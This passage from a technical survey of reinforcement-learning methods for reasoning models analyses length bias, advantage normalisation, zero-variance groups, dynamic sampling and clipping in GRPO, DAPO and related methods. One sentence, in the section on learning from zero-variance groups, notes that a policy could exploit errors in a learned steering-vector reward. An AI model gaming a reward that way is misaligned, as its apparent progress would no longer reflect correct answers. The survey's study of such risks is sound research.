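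SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two other replications of R1-Zero, also reported growing responses. Both used PPO instead of GRPO, but Liu and colleagues found that their PPO code divides by response length. These replications therefore can't show that responses grow without the bias.

The link between length and self-checking is also weaker than it appears. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses to MATH questions contained self-checking more often than those of its base model, which already produced some before any reinforcement learning. But responses with self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

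### A rival account

Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also regard much of the growth as an artefact, but their analysis starts from PPO. They argue that wrong answers make a policy verbose, and that the effect builds up when the training set contains many problems the model can't solve. Their proof uses a loss averaged over the tokens of each response, so it includes the division by length that Liu and colleagues object to.

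PPO's $\lambda$ setting can produce a similar effect even without that division. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1 and the value model always predicts zero. A token $d$ positions before the end then has the advantage

$$\hat A=-\lambda^{d}$$

With $\lambda=0.95$, a token that ends the response with a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. If the policy instead writes another 100 tokens before giving the same answer, the token chosen in place of the ending gets only −0.006, so training favours delaying a wrong answer. For a right answer the signs are reversed, and training favours finishing early. An accurate value model would cancel both effects because it would already predict the final reward, but such a model is hard to train.

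Unsolvable problems may lengthen responses in PPO, but they can't do so through GRPO's reward signal, because GRPO has no $\lambda$ and the rewards provide no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a small distilled R1 model on four unsolvable olympiad problems, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think the KL term is responsible, since it was the only part of the loss still active and short responses probably incur a smaller penalty.

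Fatemi and colleagues also trained on problems that the model sometimes solves, using three sets of four AIME problems on which the starting model was right 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose on every set while responses got shorter. This shows that accuracy can improve without longer responses, at least for a model that already writes thousands of tokens per problem. It is weaker evidence about R1-Zero, which started from a base model with short responses, and a model could memorise a set of only four problems.

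In their view, longer responses can still be useful. The loss would first make responses longer, and training would then reinforce the longer ones that happen to reach the right answer. Length and accuracy would then rise together, even though better reasoning did not start the growth.

### When the bias shortens responses

The length bias favours short right answers and long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, from the Chinese company Meituan, therefore concludes that whether the bias shortens or lengthens responses depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is usually right should drift towards shorter responses, and one that is usually wrong towards longer ones.

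This rule of thumb needs a qualification for GRPO, because the total advantages of right and wrong answers are equal and opposite at any accuracy. In a group of eight with six right answers, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Higher accuracy gives the policy more right answers to learn from, but each has a smaller advantage. Accuracy can therefore change the direction only if something else upsets this balance.

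In GSPO, the variant that clips whole responses, uneven clip limits remove more wrong answers than right ones from the gradient, so the preference for short right answers prevails. The Meituan team sets the limits on a response's ratio at 0.998 and 1.0025. A wrong answer whose ratio has fallen by 0.22% therefore stops contributing to the gradient, while a right answer whose ratio has risen by the same amount still contributes.

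The team observed this when it trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also reads images, on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, though only the loss differed. Adding the mathematics problems from DAPO's training set was enough to make responses grow under GSPO as well, which the team attributes to the more complex reasoning these problems require.

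The paper's own method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the length of the response:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|\,\min\left(s_i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\right)\right]$$

The added $|o_i|$ cancels the division by length in GSPO's gradient, so at the first update LUSPO weights tokens as a constant denominator does.

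This correction made responses longer. On validation questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens after LUSPO and 2,611 after GSPO. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 11,014 after LUSPO and 6,757 after GSPO. But when Liu and colleagues removed the same division by length from GRPO, responses got shorter. A change in length after a correction therefore doesn't by itself show whether the original growth was an artefact.

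In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) describe another case in which they expect the bias to shorten outputs. Their model lists every object of a given kind in an image, so a complete answer for a crowded scene is long. The reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each spurious one. In a scene with 300 objects, a response that correctly lists 290 gets −10, while one that stops after 100 gets −200.

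Each object takes at least three outputs, for its centre, size and outline, so these responses have about 870 and 300 tokens. Under sequence-mean averaging, a token in the shorter response weighs 2.9 times as much as one in the longer. Chaybouti and colleagues argue that this makes the policy less likely to list more objects. But the incomplete response has a negative advantage, so the extra weight also increases its penalty, including the penalty for stopping early.

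The team compared sequence-mean averaging with a constant denominator and kept division by the standard deviation in both runs, so this is a cleaner test of the averaging rule than Liu and colleagues' test. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed objects that are correct with the share of real objects found.

| Objects in the image | Before reinforcement learning | Sequence-mean | Constant denominator |
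|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| 200–300 | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| More than 300 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |

The constant denominator scores 8.6 points higher on the most crowded scenes, which is consistent with the team's argument. But it also gives crowded scenes more weight, because their responses contain more tokens, and this could produce the same gain without any bias within a group. Neither explanation accounts for why it scores 4.2 points lower on scenes with 200 to 300 objects. The comparison includes scores but not response lengths, so the shortening is an inference.

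The size of the effect is also uncertain because the reported lengths conflict. The main text reports complete responses of more than 30,000 tokens, but an appendix gives a generation limit of 1,856. The smaller number fits better with scenes of up to about 600 objects and three outputs per object.

### Responses that hit the length limit

Every run also has a maximum response length, and how truncated responses are scored affects how long responses become. By default, a truncated response counts as wrong, which in the *DAPO* setup means a reward of −1 instead of +1. *DAPO* describes this as reward noise, because a response gets the same penalty whether its reasoning was bad or it merely ran out of space.

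This penalty should also discourage long responses, but sequence-mean averaging weakens it. A truncated response has the maximum length, so its penalty per token is the smallest of any wrong answer in the group.

The DAPO paper first tried masking, which leaves the tokens of truncated responses out of the loss. Training became much more stable and accuracy rose. But masking removes the penalty both for sound responses that were cut off and for responses that repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

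An implementer also has to decide whether a masked response counts towards the group's mean. Suppose three responses are right and the fourth hits the length limit and receives −1. If the trainer includes the −1, the three right answers each have an advantage of +0.58. If it leaves the −1 out, the remaining rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. *DAPO* specifies only that the loss of truncated samples is masked.

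The team's second method is a gradual penalty, which it adds to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |o|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|o|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384<|o|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |o|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

Since generation stops at 20,480 tokens, the penalty grows over the last 4,096.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
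|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however long it is. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers, and one of the right answers has 18,432 tokens while the other three responses have fewer than 16,384. The long right answer has an advantage of +0.70 and the short right answer has +1.26, so training encourages both right answers.

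GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this gradual design. If all four answers are right and one has 18,432 tokens, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the long answer's advantage is −1.73. With a penalty of only 0.05, its advantage would be the same, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty. A right answer slightly past the threshold is therefore discouraged as strongly as one near the limit.

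The same happens when all four answers are wrong. The model then learns only about length from the group. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards both kinds of group because it filters on correctness, but a team that adopts the penalty without the filter keeps them.

The Meituan team used a milder version in its LUSPO experiments, with a maximum penalty of 0.3 against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For the text models, the limit was 32,768 tokens and the penalty began at 28,672. Responses averaged 3,940 and 11,014 tokens, far below that threshold, so the penalty probably did little to restrain their growth.

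### How much of the growth remains

Removing the length bias doesn't eliminate all of the growth. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses still got longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Dr. GRPO removed most of the later growth, which brought little further reward, and much of the extra length in wrong answers. Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the growth the bias caused, and they tested only small models, so their results can't establish how much of R1-Zero's growth was an artefact.

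Responses also grew during training in larger models with LUSPO and DAPO, even though both give every token in a group equal weight. But the DAPO team found that length could stagnate or fall for long periods, so it monitors length together with validation accuracy to judge whether a run is deteriorating. The Meituan team is less cautious and treats the faster growth under LUSPO as a sign of greater ability. Accuracy rose in its runs, but its own analysis shows that the loss can change length independently of ability.

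The growth that remains is probably a response to the reward. On hard problems, a policy that writes out more steps, tries a second approach or checks a result is more likely to be right, and training reinforces the behaviors that worked. These behaviors are reasoning in a practical sense, but length alone does not show which of them, if any, became more common.

A second round of training gives an idea of how long a finished model's responses need to be. Fatemi and colleagues took two distilled R1 models, which had already learned to write long responses, and trained them further with PPO on eight MATH problems. They then chose checkpoints that produced short responses but were still reasonably accurate.

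| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger. Fatemi and colleagues say accuracy held up, and the averages over all four benchmarks did rise slightly, but the whole rise comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Some of that gain may reflect better formatting, since the training reward penalised responses without a boxed answer most heavily. On the three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points. So most of the tokens removed from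 the mathematics responses were not needed for a right answer, though a few answers may have depended on them.

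## How prompts are weighted and filtered

The averaging rules weight responses by length. Two other settings weight prompts by how often the policy solves them: the division by the group's standard deviation, and the treatment of zero-variance groups, in which every response earns the same reward. Because success rates change during training, these weights change even when the settings are fixed.

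### Division by the standard deviation

Take a group of $G$ responses with rewards of 1 and 0, of which a fraction $p$ is right. The mean reward is $p$, so a right answer scores $1-p$ above the mean and a wrong one $p$ below it. The advantages of the right answers add up to $Gp(1-p)$, and those of the wrong answers to the same number with a minus sign. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it turns the total into

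$$\frac{G\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The table compares a prompt that the policy solves half the time with one that it solves once in 16 attempts.

| Group of 16 responses | 8 right ($p=1/2$) | 1 right ($p=1/16$) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a right answer, no division | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, no division | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| Total positive advantage, no division | 4.00 | 0.94 |
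| Advantage of a right answer, with division | 1.00 | 3.87 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, with division | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| Total positive advantage, with division | 8.00 | 3.87 |

The evenly split prompt has 4.3 times the total advantage of the hard one without the division, and 2.1 times with it. An easy prompt with 15 right answers gains weight in the same way, with the signs reversed. Prompts of medium difficulty still have the most influence, but the division roughly doubles the relative influence of these hard and easy prompts. Liu and colleagues call this question-level difficulty bias.

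The division also makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. DAPO's rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, but without the division every advantage would be twice as large.

### What each version optimises

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update from a single group. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be its averages over the right and the wrong answers. At the first update after sampling, the group contributes

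$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\hat A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Removing the division changes the factor $\sigma$ to $\sigma^2$. The difference in brackets is the same in both versions and gives the direction of the update, towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick call $\sigma$ the exact size of the update, which is true only if the bracket has the same length for every group. In practice that length varies, and it is noisy when a group has only one right or only one wrong response.

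The same formula shows what training maximises. Because the average of $s_i$ over all responses is zero, the gradient of a prompt's success rate is

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{wrong}]\right)$$

For a large group, the update without the division is therefore $\nabla p$ itself, and training raises the average success rate. With the division it is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

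a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. GRPO then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so a gain of one percentage point counts about twice as much on a prompt with a success rate of 1/16 as on one with a rate of 1/2.

Dropping the division suits anyone who wants the highest average accuracy, because the version without it optimises that quantity directly. Keeping it can even out the noise between prompts. With the division, the squared advantages in any mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers, add up to $G$. If all responses are equally noisy, every mixed group therefore adds the same amount of noise to the update, whatever its difficulty. The division also gives hard prompts extra weight, which may suit a team that cares about them more than about the average. But on the hard prompt in the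 table, this weight comes from a single response with an advantage of 3.87. If that response reached the right answer by a lucky guess, training reinforces the guess almost four times as strongly as it would a right answer to the evenly split prompt.

The effect of this choice depends on the training set. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Under their formulas for large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The division lowers the gradient share of problems with success rates between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%.

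In a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight, the quarter of the prompts that started out hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 after 150 steps when advantages were divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and 0.88 when they were not. The simulation represents each prompt as a single adjustable number instead of using a language model, so progress on one prompt cannot affect another. If both versions used the same step size, part of the difference also comes from larger updates, because dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 at least doubles every update.

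### Normalising over the batch

A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch. Every prompt then has the same divisor, which changes the overall size of the update but not the balance between prompts. In a batch made up of the two groups in the table, nine of 32 responses are right, so the deviation is 0.45, and the evenly split prompt still gets 4.3 times the weight of the hard one. The method therefore behaves like Dr. GRPO with an adaptive step size, avoiding the difficulty bias while keeping advantages on a stable scale.

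The choice of mean is separate from the choice of standard deviation, and the term "batch normalisation" can leave unclear which mean is used. The calculation above subtracts each group's own mean. If the code subtracts the batch mean instead, while still dividing by the batch standard deviation, responses in a zero-variance group no longer have zero advantage. In a batch with the same overall success rate as above, each of the 16 responses in an all-wrong group would get an advantage of −0.63, and training would push their probabilities down.

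Lian (2025) states in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that batch normalisation outperforms group normalisation, citing Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues argue for not dividing by the standard deviation at all, rather than for computing it over the batch. There are good theoretical reasons to prefer the batch standard deviation to the group one, but this citation doesn't provide experimental support for them.

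### Zero-variance groups

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes setting every advantage in a zero-variance group to zero as the standard implementation. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the probability of such a group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

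A policy that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy on a prompt loses most of the training signal from that prompt. The DAPO team saw the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct rise throughout training. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, because the reward curve alone may not show that few prompts still provide a signal.

Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups across Big-Math would have zero variance at a group size of 8, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. Llama solved 11.2% of the problems either never or always in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick describe these problems as beyond the reach of any group size, which is too strong because, as the table shows, a problem with a true success rate of 1% yields 64 failures in a row about half the time.

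Zero-variance groups also weaken the difficulty bias. The hard prompt in the earlier example, with a success rate of 1/16, gives 16 wrong answers in 36% of its groups. With the division, its total advantage averages 2.95 over all its groups, compared with 7.74 for the evenly split prompt. The ratio is now 2.6, so the division raises the hard prompt's relative weight by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.1. Without the division, the ratio stays at 4.3 for any group size, because the mixed groups have enough total advantage to make up for the zero-variance ones. The objective that standard GRPO follows therefore depends on the group size as well as the formula. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the division raises the share of the gradient on very hard and very easy prompts only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

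When the loss includes a KL term, groups whose responses all get the same reward still contribute to the gradient. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which GRPO on unsolvable problems shortened responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update, so training on these problems mainly kept the policy close to the reference model.

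Without a KL term, a zero-variance group contributes no gradient. Removing it cannot change the direction of any other group's gradient, but it can change three things about the batch.

If a batch has 512 prompts and 40% of the groups have zero reward variance, only 307 groups affect the update, and its random noise is about 1.3 times what 512 mixed groups would give. Averaging over all 512 groups also makes the gradient 40% smaller than averaging over the 307 mixed ones. With token-mean averaging over the whole batch, the reduction depends on the length of the responses in the zero-variance groups. AdamW should cancel much of a steady change in scale, but not the additional noise.

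The third change is that a filtered batch contains fewer very easy or very hard prompts. But filtering removes only groups that had no gradient, so the composition of the remaining mixed groups stays the same. Refilling the batch adds more mixed groups with the same composition on average.

### Dynamic sampling step by step

*DAPO* keeps the number of mixed groups constant through dynamic sampling.

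1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. A rule scores every response.
3. The trainer discards groups with no right answer or no wrong answer and stores the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 prompts, the trainer returns to the first step. The policy has not changed in the meantime, so all the stored responses come from the same policy.
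5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and takes its gradient steps.

The trainer discards the group but keeps the prompt in the training set, so a prompt that is too hard now can be sampled again later, when the policy may sometimes solve it.

Dynamic sampling requires generating more responses. If 40% of groups have zero reward variance, filling the buffer takes 853 prompts on average, or about 13,650 responses instead of 8,192. The number of extra responses grows as the policy improves, because more groups contain only correct answers. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling raised the success rate on the hardest prompts fastest, but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

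The DAPO paper plots accuracy against training steps, but a step with dynamic sampling may use far more responses than a step without it. A run can therefore look faster on such a plot merely because it used more data. The same problem applies to the paper's statement that DAPO surpassed DeepSeek's result with half the training steps. A fair control would be plain GRPO with larger batches. At a zero-variance rate of 40%, a plain batch of 853 prompts contains 512 mixed groups on average and requires about as much sampling as filling a batch of 512 with dynamic sampling.

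The DAPO paper argues that the extra sampling adds little time. When a trainer waits for all responses before updating the policy, the longest few determine how long generation takes, and more prompts can run alongside them. This holds if the hardware has room for the additional prompts while the long responses finish. If the buffer is still not full afterwards, the trainer has to start another round and wait for its longest responses as well. The paper also reports that total training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer steps.

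### How much comes from dropping all-wrong groups

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that GRPO outperforms simpler methods mainly because it ignores groups in which every response is wrong. Their baseline is Reinforce, the plain policy gradient, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no subtraction of the mean. In an all-wrong group, Reinforce pushes down the probability of every response, while GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. Such groups are common for a weak model, since a prompt with a 10% success rate produces four wrong answers out of four 66% of the time.

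They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sampled four responses per prompt, and compared six versions of Reinforce by the reward during training.

- The original version served as the baseline.
- Removing all-wrong groups gave the largest improvement.
- Removing all-right groups helped little.
- Removing both kinds gave a slightly better reward and better-behaved entropy.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well as removing both kinds added little.
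- Subtracting the group mean without any filter did not improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from its starting point.

The final accuracies, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, are consistent with the claim about filtering. Reinforce-Rej removes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since neither has any variance in reward. RAFT++ trains only on right answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
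|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |

GRPO outperforms Reinforce by 2.4 points on the first model and 4.2 on the second, and adding filtering to Reinforce is enough to close the gap. But the filtered version, Reinforce-Rej, removes groups whose responses are all correct as well as groups whose responses are all wrong, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the all-wrong groups. The evidence that they cause most of the harm comes from one model's training curves, and there are no benchmark scores for removing only those groups.

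The result for subtracting the mean also fits poorly with the explanation. In an all-wrong group the mean is −1, so subtracting it leaves zero for every response. This version therefore ignores the same groups that Reinforce-Rej removes, yet it showed no gain. It performs poorly and standard GRPO performs well, but they differ only in that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a step that Xiong and colleagues consider unimportant based on their ablation.

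Some of this may come from how the two methods weight mixed groups. If one answer out of four is right, Reinforce-Rej gives it +1 and each wrong answer −1, while subtracting the mean gives +1.5 and −0.5. The average step size may also differ if the filter removes groups with identical rewards from the denominator. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that all-wrong groups harm a method without a baseline. It doesn't show that filtering would improve GRPO, which already gets no gradient from these groups when there is no KL term.

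RAFT++ performs nearly as well as GRPO although it discards every wrong answer, including those in mixed groups. It learned faster at first, but its entropy fell quickly and GRPO overtook it. This suggests that wrong answers help preserve variety during training, at least when their group also contains right ones.

### Tests of dynamic sampling

In a December 2025 comparison, Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle with and without dynamic sampling, using eight responses per prompt, and found no benefit from it. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Dynamic sampling also made each step take over 25% longer. The DAPO team, by contrast, attributes a gain of eight points to dynamic sampling on a much larger model.

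Lian's abstract adds that DAPO gives the best overall results with dynamic sampling switched off. The evidence against dynamic sampling comes only from the Countdown curves, because the benchmark scores cover only DAPO without it. Those scores compare DAPO's other changes with GRPO and PPO. DAPO scored 53.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO and 50.3% for PPO. On MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, the three methods differed by less than one point.

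It is also unclear whether Lian's experiment tested DAPO's version of dynamic sampling. Lian explains the result by saying that dynamic sampling may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones, so that training reinforces the best of those. DAPO's rule can't do this, since it keeps or discards whole groups. Either Lian's code implements a different method, or the drop in accuracy needs another explanation, such as overfitting to a narrow task after more effective updates per step. Lian also observed that dynamic sampling raised the value of the training objective, but this is little evidence of learning, because removing zeros from an average changes its value even when the policy stays the same.

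Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025), in *LSPO*, describe earlier filters of this kind as mainly saving time and leaving the final model largely unchanged, but they did not test this. Their method applies the zero-variance filter, then keeps only the prompts whose average response length is in the shortest 30% or between the 65th and 95th percentiles.

The length filter discards groups that have a gradient, so unlike dynamic sampling, it changes the direction of the update. Chen and colleagues trained every model for 24 hours, so the time each method spent on extra sampling counted toward the limit. Adding the length filter to the zero-variance filter raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.4 points across two models and three loss functions. The comparison doesn't measure the zero-variance filter's contribution, because both sides use it, but a fixed time budget would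 be the right way to measure that too.

### Choosing prompts before sampling

Dynamic sampling filters out useless groups only after generating their responses. Some methods instead try to predict which prompts will produce such groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, which skips prompts that are likely, based on their past rewards, to give a zero-variance group. *LEEPS* (2026) chooses each batch before sampling, aiming for a high share of mixed groups while still trying prompts whose usefulness is uncertain. It generates no additional responses to make this selection.

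Another option is to vary the group size. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO with the division needs 11 responses to reach 95% of its large-group gradient on a prompt with a 50% success rate, but 69 on a prompt with a 5% success rate. With a fixed group size, medium prompts therefore get more responses than necessary and hard ones get too few.

Both approaches need an estimate of each prompt's difficulty, and small samples give poor estimates. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 MATH problems, counting a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With eight attempts, a problem meets that threshold only if every attempt fails, which happens 17% of the time for a problem with a true success rate of 20%.

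Two measurements with 8 to 16 attempts per problem agreed on only 63% to 73% of the problems that either labelled hard. Chakma and colleagues project that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. Most of the instability came from sampling, not from changes in the model. With 32 attempts, two evaluations of the same checkpoint agreed on 80% of the hard problems, only slightly more than the 75% for models from separate training runs.

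Such errors matter most when a team removes prompts permanently. Chakma and colleagues looked at 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. In 128 later attempts, the model solved 116 of them at least once. They also found that the reward on hard problems the literature calls "unlearnable" rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, about a third of the rate for problems called learnable. Filtering these problems out permanently would have lost that progress. Dynamic sampling also misses the signal when every response in a group happens to be wrong, but it can sample the prompt again later.

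### Learning from zero-variance groups

Other methods try to give zero-variance groups a training signal. All-wrong groups are more useful to target than all-correct ones because they come from problems the policy has yet to learn.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks wrong answers using the model's internal activations. Before training, the method samples responses from the reference model, checks them, and looks for an activation pattern that distinguishes right responses from wrong ones. During training, a response scores higher the more closely its activations match the pattern of right answers. This score replaces the missing advantage when every answer in a group is wrong. In mixed groups, it adds a ranking among the wrong answers, which GRPO would otherwise treat alike.

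The score is a learned measure of resemblance to a right answer, so the policy could exploit its errors. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of the same risk. The pattern also comes from the model before training, so it may fit the policy less well as the policy changes. A test of this method should check whether the score still predicts correctness late in training.

RL-ZVP, another method that *EP-GRPO* describes, computes advantages from the policy's entropy at each token, which it can measure without checking whether any answer is right. Entropy indicates where the policy was uncertain and might usefully change, but not which change would lead to a correct answer.

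A simpler way to learn from zero-variance groups is to compare each reward with a fixed number instead of the group mean. Bay and Yearick mention such a method, which gives every response in these groups a nonzero advantage. But in an all-wrong group, this again lowers the probability of every response, and the Reinforce experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that doing so can harm training.

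*What Broke & Why* suggests using a reward with a range of values instead of only 0 and 1. For a programming task, this could be the share of tests that a solution passes, so that two failed solutions can receive different rewards. The result depends on what the additional values measure. Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference in reward into full-sized advantages, as with DAPO's length penalty. Rewards of 0 and 1 avoid this because the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of 16 is 0.24.

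Other methods keep the verifiable reward but make the problem easier. Chakma and colleagues mention some that give the policy part of a solution, or other privileged information, when it fails on its own. If some responses then succeed, the group becomes mixed and GRPO can compare right answers with wrong ones as usual. The policy won't have this help later, so the value of these methods depends on whether the improvement carries over to the original problem.

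## Clipping and its asymmetric version

Every token in a group with both right and wrong answers has a nonzero advantage, but clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to keep the policy's samples varied, and later work finds that the upper and lower limits affect variety in opposite ways. Clipping may also change a model's behaviour when the rewards are random, though researchers disagree about whether this explains why some models become more accurate under such rewards.

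### When a token loses its gradient

Where clipping doesn't act, the gradient of a token's term in the objective is

$$\nabla_\theta u=\rho\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Whether it acts depends on the sign of the advantage and on the ratio $\rho$.

| | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ | Ratio between the limits | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
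| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

Clipping therefore never blocks a correction. If a token in a wrong answer has become more likely since sampling, training still pushes its probability down. The push is proportional to $\rho$, so it is three times as strong for a token that has become three times as likely, and it has no upper limit.

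Unless the sampling and training software compute different probabilities, every ratio is one at the first update after sampling and all tokens are in the middle column, so clipping matters only when a trainer takes several steps per rollout. *DAPO* takes 16 steps per rollout, as R1-Zero did. Each response is used in only one step, so any change in a token's ratio comes from earlier updates on other responses, such as those that begin the same way.

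Even then, a ratio can overshoot its limit. A token with a ratio of 1.19 still has its full gradient, and the next step may raise the ratio to 1.4.

### DAPO's argument for a higher upper limit

In the DAPO team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. This is entropy collapse. At a single position in a response, the entropy is

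$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. A policy with very low entropy rarely tries a new approach, and more of its groups have zero variance.

The team blames the upper clip limit because it restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. The table shows the probability at which the limit takes effect and how far the token's logit (the score the model converts into a probability) has to rise to reach that probability if all other logits stay the same.

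| Probability at sampling | Limit with $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Limit with $\varepsilon=0.28$ | Logit rise with 0.2 | Logit rise with 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.79 | Never |
| 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.15 | Never | Never |

A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 0.999 without reaching the clipping limit, because its limit is above 1, but a token with probability 0.01 loses its gradient after gaining 0.2 percentage points. If the unlikely token begins a useful new line of reasoning, training can reinforce it only slowly.

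The effect of clip-higher looks small for one rollout but compounds, because each new rollout measures ratios from the updated policy. If a token gained exactly the permitted factor every time, rising from 0.01 to 0.5 would take

$$\frac{\ln 50}{\ln 1.2}\approx 21.5\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\ln 50}{\ln 1.28}\approx 15.8$$

rollouts, so 22 with the standard limit and 16 with the higher one. These numbers only illustrate the difference, since a ratio can overshoot its limit.

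DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.2. A looser limit would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens in wrong answers close to zero, and the policy would then hardly ever sample those tokens again.

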